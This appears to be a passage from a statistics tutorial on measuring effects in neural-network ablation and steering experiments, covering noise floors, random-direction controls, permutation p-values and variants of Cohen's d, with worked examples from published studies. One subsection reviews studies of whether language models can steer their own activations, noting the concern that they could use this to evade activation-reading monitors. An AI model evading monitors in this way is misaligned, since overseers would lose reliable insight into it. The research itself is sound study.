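Readers need the results from each ablation method tried, not only from the one that separates the groups best. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares heads linked to reasoning with heads from the base model. Mean ablation of either set lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The researchers then relied on zero ablation, and they interpret a large effect only as evidence of what happens when the heads are switched off completely. The two methods lead to different conclusions about whether the reasoning heads are special.

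### The numerical noise floor

The noise floor is the change in the outcome that rounding alone can produce. It matters most in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format in which the gaps between representable values grow with the size of the number. The format can represent only multiples of 0.0625 between 8 and 16, and only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the noise in a small model by processing the same texts alone and in batches of 32. They recorded the gap between the two highest logits at 32,640 positions. In bfloat16, about half of the gaps didn't change, but one in a thousand changed by 0.375 or more. With 32-bit numbers, one in a thousand changed by 0.000055 or more.

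The noise can be larger than that. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), processing questions in batches of eight instead of singly changed the scores of the answer options by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. Repeating the same batch gave exactly the same scores, so repeated runs won't reveal this noise. In the extreme case, from *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the small model Pythia-70M had logits around 1,000. At that size, adjacent bfloat16 values are 8 apart, while the top two logits typically differed by only 0.73.

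Suppose an ablation changes a logit difference by 0.02. In bfloat16, the change will probably show up as zero on most prompts and as 0.0625 or more on a few. Averaging over many prompts can recover the true value if the rounding errors point in different directions, but not if a change in batch shape pushes many prompts the same way. Running the network with and without the intervention in batches of the same shape therefore helps. Yavuz also put an unmodified copy of the prompt in every batch.

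Rounding can also hide small effects in a control, since a random neuron with a small effect may register as exactly zero. The zeros in Yavuz's first experiment don't have this problem, because Yavuz reran it with 32-bit numbers after bfloat16 proved too coarse for the effects of single neurons. The second experiment used bfloat16 because memory was limited, and repeated measurements put its noise floor at 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. When looking for pairs of neurons whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects, Yavuz ignored differences below three times the noise floor, and so would have missed interactions smaller than about 0.4 to 1.5 logits.

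### The difference from the control

A random direction can have a real effect of its own. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered the model OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, trying to raise or lower the share of events that change the relations between characters. They generated 100 stories per condition and used the same 100 sampling seeds, which fix the random choice of tokens, in every condition. Their control was a single random direction with the same strength, at right angles to the steering vector. These are the changes in percentage points at the second-highest strength, with 95% intervals:

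| Steering | Compared with no steering | Compared with the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.1 (12.5 to 21.9) | +23.7 (18.7 to 28.6) |
| Away from social events | −24.4 (−28.9 to −19.8) | −17.8 (−21.9 to −13.6) |
| Random direction | −6.6 (−11.2 to −1.9) | |

The push away from social events looks stronger than the push towards them when both are compared with no steering, but weaker when both are compared with the random direction. The order reversed in the same way at the highest strength, where the random direction lowered the share by 7.8 points (2.7 to 12.9).

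Whether an effect counts as significant can depend on the comparison. At half the strength in the table, steering towards social events raised the share by 3.6 points compared with no steering, with an interval of −1.3 to 8.5. Compared with the random direction, the gain was 6.7 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 11.1, but about 3 of those points came from the random direction lowering the share. A paper should therefore report both comparisons.

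The difference from the control needs its own interval. For each prompt, one subtracts the control's effect from the effect of the real intervention:

$e_i = d_i(\text{real}) - d_i(\text{control})$

The mean and standard error of these differences give the usual confidence interval. The subtraction again removes whatever the two effects on a prompt share.

In network A of the invented example, ablating the chosen head lowered the logit difference by 0.7, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.94. Suppose the team also ablates 20 random heads, one at a time, and averages their drops for each prompt. The mean drop is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 1.0, which gives an interval of 0.20 to 0.60. The two intervals overlap, but the interval for the mean difference of 0.3 can still exclude zero. If the two drops have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard deviation of their difference is 1.11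 and the interval is 0.08 to 0.52. Ablating the chosen head then lowers the logit difference more than ablating the average random head, but the excess is less than half of the 0.7 that the team would have reported without a control.

### How many controls to draw

The interval from 0.08 to 0.52 shows how the difference might change with new prompts, but not whether the chosen head is unusual, because some random heads may do far more damage than the average one. To find out, the team can rank the chosen head against the random ones.

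Suppose that none of the 20 random heads lowers the logit difference by as much as 0.7. If the chosen head were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it would come first with a probability of 1/21, or about 0.048. This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme when the head is nothing special. In general, if $b$ of $m$ random draws match or exceed the real effect,

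$p = \dfrac{b+1}{m+1}$

With 20 random directions, the p-value can't go below 1/21, however large the effect and however many prompts the team uses. With a single random direction, as in the story experiment, it can't go below 1/2. Jung and colleagues report much smaller p-values, but those concern variation between stories, so they show that the steering vector differs from this particular random direction, not from random directions in general.

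Dividing $b$ by $m$ would give a p-value of zero here. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this calculation produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a result counts as significant when $b$ is 0 or 1. An intervention drawn from the same distribution as the controls would meet that threshold 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

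Raj's comparison with the 97.5th percentile has the same weakness. The 97.5th percentile of 20 values normally lies between the two largest, so an arbitrary direction would exceed it 5% to 10% of the time instead of 2.5%. Raj therefore treats these counts as descriptive. About 5 to 10 of the 109 settings would be expected to pass by chance, and the lowest count was 79, so the overall result is secure even though no single setting is strong evidence. But the 109 settings aren't independent, because they reuse 28 steering vectors at different strengths and in both directions.

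The only way to get a smaller p-value for a single vector is to use more draws, and testing several kinds of control raises the number needed. Luo and colleagues wanted a p-value below 0.01 and began with 100 draws for each of three kinds of control. After correcting for three tests, the smallest p-value they could get was 3/101, or about 0.03, so they increased the draws to 320 for each kind.

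## Computing Cohen's d and related effect sizes

A researcher can compare a drop of 1.1 logits with the model's own behaviour, with a control, or with ordinary variation, such as that between prompts. For the last comparison, the researcher divides the drop by a standard deviation, called the standardiser.

The best-known standardised effect size is Cohen's d, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen. It is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. This definition does not specify which standard deviation to use, so "Cohen's d" can refer to several quantities. In the invented example, their values range from 0.55 to 2.40.

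### Two separate groups

Cohen's formula for two independent groups, with means $M_1$ and $M_0$, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_0$, and sizes $n_1$ and $n_0$, is

$d = \dfrac{M_1 - M_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\dfrac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}}$

Cohen's d with a pooled standard deviation suits a comparison between five networks trained in the usual way and five trained without a certain kind of layer, or between two different sets of prompts. When the groups are equally large, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of their variances.

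Pooling assumes that both groups have the same true standard deviation. An intervention can easily break this assumption by making a network's output more variable. Suppose the ablation in the invented example still lowered the mean by 1.1 logits but also raised the standard deviation from 2.0 to 4.0. The pooled standard deviation would be 3.16, which matches neither condition's, and d would fall from 0.55 to 0.35.

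Glass's delta avoids this by using only the control group's standard deviation:

$\Delta = \dfrac{M_1 - M_0}{s_0}$

In this example, Glass's delta stays at 0.55 however the ablation changes the spread, because it divides the mean difference by the control group's standard deviation alone. Gene Glass proposed it in 1976 for studies that compare several treatments with one control group, so that treatments with the same mean effect get the same effect size. An experiment that ablates thirty heads one at a time in the same network is a study of this kind. If the two groups have equal spreads, pooling estimates the standardiser more precisely because it uses data from both.

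### The same prompts with and without the intervention

Most intervention experiments run the same prompts twice, so each prompt has its own effect. One option is to divide the mean per-prompt effect $\bar D$ by the average of the two standard deviations:

$d_{av} = \dfrac{\bar D}{(s_1+s_0)/2}$

In the invented example, both standard deviations are 2.0, so $d_{av}$ is 1.1/2.0, or 0.55. It measures the drop relative to how much prompts differ from one another.

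Paired d divides by the standard deviation of the per-prompt effects instead:

$d_z = \dfrac{\bar D}{s_D}$

This gives 1.1/1.2, or 0.92. A large paired d means the effect is consistent across prompts, but not necessarily large. Multiplying paired d by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the t statistic of the usual paired test, so this version of d, together with n, determines statistical significance.

The two are linked by $r$, the correlation between a prompt's outcome with the intervention and its outcome without it. The variance of a difference is

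$s_D^2 = s_1^2 + s_0^2 - 2r\,s_1 s_0$

If both standard deviations equal $s$, this becomes $2s^2(1-r)$. Taking the square root and dividing the mean effect by it gives

$d_z = \dfrac{\bar D}{s\sqrt{2(1-r)}} = \dfrac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$

The invented standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.2 imply a correlation of 0.82, so the square root is 0.6, and 0.55/0.6 is 0.92, as before. The table below keeps the drop at 1.1 logits and changes only the correlation.

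| Correlation $r$ | Paired d as a multiple of d | Paired d when d is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.82 | 1.67 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 3.16 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 7.07 | 3.89 |

At a correlation of 0.99, paired d is about seven times as large as d. Correlations this high are rare in psychology, where the formulas come from, because people's scores on the same test vary from one sitting to the next. In a network, only the intervention changes between the two runs, so if it has little effect, the outcomes barely change and the correlation is close to 1.

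Paired d can therefore be enormous for a trivial effect. Suppose a component adds 0.01 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between prompts. Ablating it gives a paired d of 10, while $d_{av}$ is 0.005. A paper that reports only "d = 10" would mislead most readers. $d_{av}$ or Glass's delta is a better measure of the size of an effect, and paired d should always be labeled as paired d.

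### Three answers from the invented data

The team could also treat each network as one observation. The three mean drops are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.6, with a standard deviation of

$\sqrt{\dfrac{(-0.4)^2 + (-0.1)^2 + 0.5^2}{2}} = 0.458$

Dividing 1.1 by this gives 2.40. It is again a paired d, but with networks instead of prompts as the observations.

| Calculation | Effect size | Variation in the divisor |
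|---|---|---|
| 1.1/2.0 | 0.55 | Logit difference, between prompts |
| 1.1/1.2 | 0.92 | Drop, between prompts in one network |
| 1.1/0.458 | 2.40 | Mean drop, between networks |

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By those labels, the same ablation has a medium effect, a large effect, or an effect three times the threshold for large. Cohen offered the labels only for cases with no better basis for judgement, and warned that they depend on the field and the method.

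Paired d also depends on less visible choices about how to combine the data. If the team puts all 300 drops into one list, the standard deviation also includes the differences between networks and rises to 1.25, so paired d falls to 0.88. If it first averages each prompt's drop over the three networks, the standard deviation could fall to as little as 0.69 if the drops in different networks are uncorrelated, which would raise paired d to 1.59. Averaging several sampled answers to each prompt also raises d, because it removes noise from the standardiser without changing the raw effect.

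### Hedges' correction for small samples

Cohen's d tends to be too large in small samples because it divides by the sample standard deviation, which is sometimes far too low by chance. With three normally distributed observations, the sample standard deviation is less than half the true one about 22% of the time, an error that by itself more than doubles d.

In 1981, Larry Hedges worked out the factor that removes this bias. The corrected value is Hedges' g:

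$g = J(m)\,d, \qquad J(m) = \dfrac{\Gamma(m/2)}{\sqrt{m/2}\;\Gamma\big((m-1)/2\big)} \approx 1 - \dfrac{3}{4m-1}$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and $m$ is the number of degrees of freedom used to estimate the standardiser. This is $n-1$ for $n$ paired effects and $n_1+n_0-2$ for two separate groups with a pooled standard deviation.

| Degrees of freedom | Example | Factor |
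|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mean effects from 3 networks | 0.564 |
| 4 | Mean effects from 5 networks, or two groups of 3 | 0.798 |
| 8 | Mean effects from 9 networks, or two groups of 5 | 0.903 |
| 99 | Effects on 100 prompts | 0.992 |

For the three invented networks, the correction factor of 0.564 reduces 2.40 to 1.35. The paired d of 0.92 is computed from hundreds of drops, so the correction changes it by less than 1%.

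The degrees of freedom have to match the standardiser. The team has 300 drops, but the standard deviation of 0.458 comes from three numbers, so $m$ is 2, not 299. Using 299 would leave the 2.40 almost unchanged.

Hedges' factor corrects the average of d over many repetitions of an experiment but does little to make any single estimate more reliable. With 2 degrees of freedom, the variance of g is infinite, so very inaccurate values occasionally occur. With only two networks, the average of d does not exist, so no factor can correct it. The 1.35 is a better estimate than 2.40, but neither deserves much weight without a confidence interval.

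### Rates of behaviour

When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether a response contains blackmail, Cohen's h compares the two rates $p_1$ and $p_0$:

$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}$

The arcsine deals with the fact that the sampling error of a rate depends on the rate itself and shrinks near 0% and 100%. After the transformation, the error is about the same everywhere. The scale stretches at both ends, so a fall of 5 percentage points gives quite different values:

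| Fall in the rate | Size of h |
|---|---|
| 50% to 45% | 0.10 |
| 20% to 15% | 0.13 |
| 5% to 0% | 0.45 |

This suits rare behaviours, where eliminating the last few cases may matter more than a small change in a common one. It also makes h unstable when rates are near 0% or 100%. A fall from 5% to 0% gives an h of 0.45, but a fall from 5% to 1% gives only 0.25, so in a test with 100 responses, a single response can nearly halve h.

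In the invented example, the ablation lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 92.6%, which gives an h of about 0.25, compared with a d of 0.55 for the logit difference. Like d with a pooled standard deviation, h does not account for the pairing of prompts. For a given starting accuracy, h is the same whether an ablation makes 5 of 100 right answers wrong or makes 25 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, because accuracy falls by 5 points in both cases.

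### Assumptions and skewed outcomes

All these formulas treat the observations as independent. Suppose the 100 prompts come from five templates with 20 variations each, and the template almost entirely determines the drop. The estimate of d is only slightly affected, because the sample variance is at most about 19% too low on average. Its precision is affected more, and is closer to that of five observations than of 100. A researcher who enters 100 into a formula for the standard error or for Hedges' factor will be far too confident in the estimate.

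Cohen's d also depends on how much the chosen prompts vary in difficulty. If the team had picked prompts of nearly equal difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2.0, the same drop of 1.1 would give a d of 2.2. That value describes the effect fairly only if those prompts represent the kind of sentence the claim is about. This dependence makes d hard to compare between studies with different prompts.

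The usual interpretation of d also assumes roughly normal distributions with similar spreads. A d of 0.55 then means that the average ablated prompt scores lower than about 71% of intact ones. If the outcomes are skewed, this conversion fails, and a few extreme values can dominate both the mean and the standard deviation.

A measure based on ranks is safer for skewed data. The probability of superiority is the chance that a random value from one condition, $X$, exceeds a random value from the other, $Y$, with ties counting half. Cliff's delta puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

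$A = P(X > Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = Y), \qquad \delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y) = 2A - 1$

To compute $A$ and $\delta$, one compares every value in one condition with every value in the other and counts how often each condition has the larger value. For normal distributions with equal spread, $A$ equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d$ of 0.55 then corresponds to an $A$ of 65% and a $\delta$ of 0.30.

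That calculation compares random pairs of prompts. For paired data, one can compute the share of prompts on which the outcome fell. In the invented example, that share is about 82% if the drops are normally distributed with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 1.2.

Suppose instead that the ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.1 on 90 prompts and by 10 on the remaining 10. The mean drop is still about 1.1, but the standard deviation is 3.0, so paired d is only 0.37, even though the share of prompts on which the outcome fell is 100%. Paired d is low because the effect is very strong on ten prompts, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from d alone.

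Rank-based measures have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how large the effect is. A drop of 0.001 logits on every prompt would also give 100%, so these measures need to be reported with the raw effect. For data this lopsided, a plot of the per-prompt effects is more informative than any single number.

### Published use in the neurofeedback experiments

Several groups have used these measures to study whether language models can control their own activations, much as people in neurofeedback watch a live signal of their brain activity and try to change it. The experiments on models change the text and measure the activations, the reverse of an ablation. The outcome is usually the activations' position along some direction, which has no natural unit, so a standardised effect size is a sensible choice.

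In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families up to 256 example sentences. They labeled each sentence 0 or 1, depending on which side of a threshold the model's own activations fell along a chosen direction. One direction separated morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The model then had to imitate one of the labels, either by writing a new sentence or while processing a sentence they supplied.

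The raw effect was the mean position when imitating label 1 minus the mean position when imitating label 0. Li and colleagues divided it by the pooled standard deviation, treating the two conditions as independent groups. This puts effects along directions with very different amounts of variation on a common scale.

The effect grew with the number of examples and was largest for the moral direction. It was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence, and close to zero in early layers. Li and colleagues concluded that models can control some of their activations and might use this to evade monitors that read them. But d alone does not show why the effect was smaller for supplied sentences. The shift may have been smaller, or the spread larger, since these sentences were drawn at random from a data set. Reporting the means and standard deviations separately would distinguish these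 explanations.

For directions that the examples did not target, the sign of the effect has no clear meaning, so the analysis used the absolute value of d. Absolute values don't cancel out when averaged, so with two groups of 100, even a direction that the prompt does not affect has an average absolute d of about 0.11. Small absolute values are therefore weak evidence of an effect.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that a model could succeed without any access to its activations, by noticing that the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts and writing another one like them. Even with a supplied sentence, the model's activations might reflect the kind sentence it was preparing to write. They therefore told each model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, without saying what the score measured.

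The score came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as positive sentiment from the activations. A higher probe output raised the score in one condition and lowered it in another. The raw effect was the difference in probe output between these two conditions at the last turn. This comparison was essential because the middle-layer sentiment probe's output rose over the session even when the scores were random. The standardiser was again the pooled standard deviation, here across 245 or 256 sentences. Aoki and colleagues also asked the model to classify the sentence afterwards, for example as positive or negative, and compared the rates of its answers with Cohen's h.

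Across four models, three data sets, five layers and both outcomes, 45 of 120 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. All values of d and h were below 0.5. When Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment and told the models that the score came from their activations, 38 tests were significant, with a maximum d of 0.25 and h of 0.49. They call all of these effects small, although an h of 0.49 is practically medium by Cohen's labels. They concluded that the models had no reliable control.

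Their significance tests and their d use different standardisers. For probe output, the test pairs each sentence with itself, so with 256 sentences the t statistic is 16 times the paired d, and a paired d of 0.2 gives a p-value below 0.001. If a sentence's two outputs had a correlation of 0.99, the corresponding d would be only 0.03. A result can therefore be highly significant even when d is tiny, because the shift can be consistent but small compared with the differences between sentences.

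The direction of the effects is the better evidence against reliable control. Of the 60 one-sided tests on probe output, 24 were significant in the intended direction, but at least eleven had p-values of 0.996 or more, so the output moved the wrong way by more than chance would readily explain. The values of d alone, all described as below 0.5, would not have shown this.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) partly revised that conclusion in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They also fixed the sentence, but asked models either to raise or to lower the score, and compared each session with sessions that displayed random scores. The effect was the difference between the two instructions after subtracting these controls, averaged over 40 sentences and 42 measures of the activations, called readouts. Three of ten models moved the readouts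 as instructed. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest effect, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero, including Qwen3-32B, which had also produced few significant results for Aoki and colleagues.

These effects are in raw points, but the scale is a kind of standardisation, because 100 points is the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set of sentences. If a readout is roughly normally distributed, that distance is 4.65 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 21.5 points. The three effects are then about 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02 standard deviations. They are tiny compared with the differences between sentences, but the effects in the two Qwen models lasted for most of the 30 turns.

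The effects were far larger when the models could write their own sentences. Gemma-4-31B moved its own readouts by 24 points, or about 1.1 standard deviations. But it moved other models' readouts by similar amounts without access to their activations. Baldelli and colleagues therefore attribute the large effects at least partly to learning which sentences score well. A large d in the free-writing version of Li and colleagues' experiment may have the same explanation. When the words are fixed, a few recent models seem to have very slight control over their activations.

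## What a standardised effect size can and cannot compare

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two means in units of standard deviation, so two values of d are comparable only if both standard deviations describe the same kind of variation. In studies of people, this is often roughly true. Two teams that measure the heights of randomly chosen adults in one country will get nearly the same standard deviation, because it reflects how much height varies among adults there.

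In a network experiment, the researcher largely sets the standard deviation by choosing how varied the prompts are, how randomly the model samples tokens, and how many networks to train and average over. An intervention with the same raw effect in two experiments can therefore have very different values of d.

### How design choices change d

In the invented example, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 1.1, and the standard deviation across prompts is 2.0 (a variance of 4.0). Suppose differences between templates account for 3.0 of this variance and differences between names within a template account for the other 1.0. A team that uses only one template would then get twice the d for the same drop.

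| Prompts | Variance | Standard deviation | Mean drop | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several templates, varied names | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| One template, varied names | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| One template, equally common names | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.20 |

Selecting prompts by their scores has a similar effect, which statisticians call range restriction. Suppose the team removes the easiest and hardest prompts, keeping only those with an original logit difference between 2.0 and 6.0. If the data are normally distributed, about 68% of the prompts remain and the mean drop is still 1.1. But the standard deviation of the original logit differences falls from 2.0 to 1.08, so Glass's delta, which divides by it, rises from 0.55 to 1.02.

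The sampling temperature also affects d. It controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Suppose steering raises a politeness score by 0.5 points, and the score has a variance of 1.0 between prompts and 3.0 between repeated answers to the same prompt. With one answer per prompt, the standard deviation is 2.0 and d is 0.25. Averaging ten answers per prompt cuts the variance from repeated answers to 0.3, which raises d to 0.44. At a temperature of zero, d would be 0.50 if the mean effect and the variance between prompts stayed the same.

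The number of networks matters too, because differences between networks widen the spread of pooled observations but partly cancel out in averages over networks.

### Very large values from very small spreads

Differences between training runs can be tiny, which makes d enormous. Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025), in *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks*, tested a way of training image classifiers to cope with rotated and mirrored images. They trained each type of network three times and divided the difference in mean accuracy by the pooled standard deviation between runs. These are three of their comparisons on images of handwritten digits, with standard deviations in brackets:

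| Compared with | Its accuracy | Accuracy of the new method | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, rotated images | 0.907 (0.004) | 0.915 (0.004) | 0.008 | 2.0 |
| RPP, an earlier method, rotated images | 0.908 (0.022) | 0.915 (0.004) | 0.007 | 0.4 |
| SCNN, another earlier method, mirrored images | 0.474 (0.003) | 0.947 (0.004) | 0.473 | 133.8 |

The first two differences are almost equal, but one d is five times the other because RPP's accuracy varied more from run to run. That variation is a good reason to be less sure that the new method beats RPP, but it doesn't change how much better the new method is. The values of d are also less precise than they look. They match a calculation from the rounded figures in the table, and with rounding alone the 2.0 could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.6.

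An experiment outside neural networks shows the same problem more clearly. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) compared two rules for turning a robot's laser readings into a map. As in an ablation experiment, both rules received the same inputs, which were the readings from 15 simulated runs. Across nine comparisons, the absolute value of the paired d ranged from 4.6 to 14.9.

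With one robot, the two rules were 99.25% and 99.12% accurate. That difference of 0.13 percentage points gave a d of 13.51, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.01 points. With three robots, the difference was 1.05 points, eight times as large, but d was only 6.14. Berlenko and Krinkin call the smaller difference practically negligible. In a route-planning test, both kinds of map led to a route 99.8% of the time.

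The spread is so small partly because each run's accuracy is already an average over a very large number of map cells, so most of the random variation cancels out. The same happens when each observation is a network's average score on a large test set.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reports a d of 10.98 that probably has a different cause. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, sorted 200 news articles into four topics. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 0.525 to 0.866. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the size of d partly to this large gap and partly to near-zero variance without examples, when the model failed very consistently. They warn against reading the value as a precise quantity.

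Near-zero variance is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of d, which uses the standard deviation of scores on single articles. If a model labels about half of the articles correctly, the right-or-wrong scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the largest possible, and d would be about 0.8. The reported d implies a divisor of only 0.031, which is close to the standard error of the F1 score.

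Dwivedi and Soni also report a d of 1.70 with a p-value of 0.23 for Google's Gemini Flash Lite. With 200 articles per condition, a d that large would normally give a p-value far below 0.0001. They therefore probably divided by a standard error. If so, testing four times as many articles would roughly double their d without any change in the model.

### Compressed responses in a gender-bias audit

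Small spreads can also distort comparisons between models, languages and people. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) told six language models that they had hired a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked for ratings on a personality questionnaire. They ran each model 400 times per sex in each of four languages, at a temperature of 1. They divided the difference between the ratings of women and men by the average standard deviation of the two groups.

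The largest value was for emotionality when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered in Korean. Its d of 2.04 was five times the value of 0.41 for Korean people describing themselves. Choi and colleagues also report the standard deviations, so multiplying them by d recovers the raw differences on the questionnaire's five-point scale:

| Claude's language | d | Standard deviation | Raw difference in points |
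|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.49 | 0.279 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 2.04 | 0.201 | 0.41 |
| Japanese | 1.72 | 0.306 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 1.52 | 0.236 | 0.36 |

Claude rated women as more emotional than men by the same amount in Korean as in English. The standardised effect size (d) was 37% higher in Korean only because Claude's answers varied less in that language. The largest raw difference was in Japanese.

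A deeper problem with the comparison with people is that the two standard deviations measure different things. The human one measures how much people differ from one another, while Claude's measures how much its answers vary when it rates the same imaginary candidate repeatedly. If, for illustration, the human standard deviation were 0.6 points, the raw human difference between Korean women and men would be about 0.25 points. Claude's raw difference would then be 1.7 times as large, whereas its standardised difference is five times as large. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the two measurements concern different things and present the ratio only as a comparison of magnitudes, but even that comparison depends on which kind of variation is used as the divisor.

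Choi and colleagues checked whether compressed responses, meaning answers bunched into a narrow part of the scale, could explain their results. Bunching raises d when answers cluster tightly around each group's average, because the standard deviation shrinks. But if a model avoids the ends of the scale, the difference between the groups may shrink too, which can lower d. The researchers suspected this had happened with Google's Gemini.

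Choi and colleagues compared several effect sizes. On average, d was 5.4 times as large for the three models developed mainly for English as for the three developed for East Asian languages. For raw differences, the ratio was about 4.1. The standardiser therefore accounts for part of the gap between the two groups of models, but not all of it. For Gemini, they could not fully rule out an effect of compression.

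### Why Cohen's labels do not carry over

Cohen's labels came from the behavioural sciences, where the standard deviation usually describes differences between people. The labels have no fixed meaning when a researcher can double d by using a single template.

The labels aren't consistent even within psychology. Ferguson (2009), in *An Effect Size Primer*, points out that Cohen did not match his thresholds across measures. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. By Cohen's thresholds, the d is large but the correlation is only medium, because a correlation must reach 0.5 to count as large.

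Ali and colleagues use other cut-offs, which they credit to a 2024 tutorial for AI researchers. They call values below 0.5 small, from 0.5 to 0.8 medium, from 0.8 to 1.2 large, and anything higher very large. Even with the extra category, 16 of their 19 comparisons on the digit images count as very large, including both the improvement of 0.008 and the one of 0.473.

Describing what an effect changes is more informative than giving its standardised size. A drop of 1.1 logits reduces the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's to a third of its original value, whatever the standard deviation across prompts.

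### A standardised index for steering

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about standardisation. They tested whether a steering vector pushes a model towards the meaning of an answer or only towards its letter. They built their vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C), then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

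The outcome was the difference between the log probabilities of two answers, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. With the original letters, steering changed it by 4.63. After the letters were reassigned, steering still shifted the outcome towards the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13, depending on the new order, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The effect of the vectors therefore depended mostly on the letters in this test, although in another data set it depended mostly on the meaning.

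The main tables give the effects in these raw units. An appendix adds a standardised index. For each test pair $i$, Gao and colleagues subtract the effect of a random vector from the effect of the steering vector, which gives $\delta_i$. They then compute

$D = \dfrac{\bar\delta}{SD(\delta_i)}$

and average the result over five random vectors and twelve combinations of a model and a pair of labels. They warn that the index "is not a population-level Cohen effect size".

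The warning is justified because each ratio is a kind of paired d, which measures how consistent the effect is across the chosen test pairs. Each of the 60 ratios also has its own divisor, so their average is not scaled to the variation in any single population.

Gao and colleagues compare the push towards letters with the push towards meanings by subtracting one effect from the other on each test pair and then standardising the differences. Standardising each effect first and then subtracting could give the wrong sign, because the larger effect can have the smaller index if it varies more. For example, an effect of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 has an index of 3, while an effect of 4 with a standard deviation of 2 has an index of 2.

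### The dispute over standardising

In *Standardized or simple effect size* (2009), the psychologist Thom Baguley argues that simple effects, which are expressed in their original units, are more robust and versatile than standardised effects for most purposes. He says that unreliable measurement, range restriction and differences in design distort standardised effects unless researchers correct for them. In network experiments, sampling one answer per prompt makes measurement unreliable, filtering prompts restricts their range, and a paired design offers a different standardiser from a comparison of separate groups.

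Greenland and colleagues took a harder line in epidemiology. The title of Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, already states their objection to using these quantities as measures of effect. A regression coefficient is the change in an outcome $y$ for each unit of a cause $x$. Standardising it multiplies it by the ratio of their standard deviations:

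$\beta_{\text{std}} = \beta\,\dfrac{s_x}{s_y}$

*The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* (University of Virginia Library) explains that a standardised coefficient depends on both the relationship between the variables and how much they vary in the sample.

Suppose two teams study the same steering vector, which adds 2 points to a score for each unit of strength. Other influences on the score have a standard deviation of 4 points. One team tests strengths with a standard deviation of 1 and gets a standardised coefficient of 0.45. The other tests a wider range, with a standard deviation of 3, and gets 0.83. The coefficients differ only because the teams chose different strengths to test.

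Standardising is useful when an outcome has no familiar unit. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that psychologists often use measurements specific to one study's materials. A difference of 3 points on an unfamiliar test is hard to judge, and standardising it lets readers compare it with effects on other tests. Meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, also needs standardised effects when the studies measured the same outcome on different scales, because an analyst cannot average the raw effects.

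Standardised effect sizes are also useful for planning experiments. Fritz, Morris and Richler (2012), in *Effect size estimates*, list statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect, among the things that effect sizes help to determine. Power depends on the size of an effect relative to the variation around it, which is the ratio a standardised effect size measures.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether to standardise by default, which is a smaller disagreement than the word "fallacy" suggests. The American Psychological Association, as quoted in the University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?*, usually prefers unstandardised effects when the units have practical meaning, such as cigarettes smoked per day.

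### Which network experiments each argument fits

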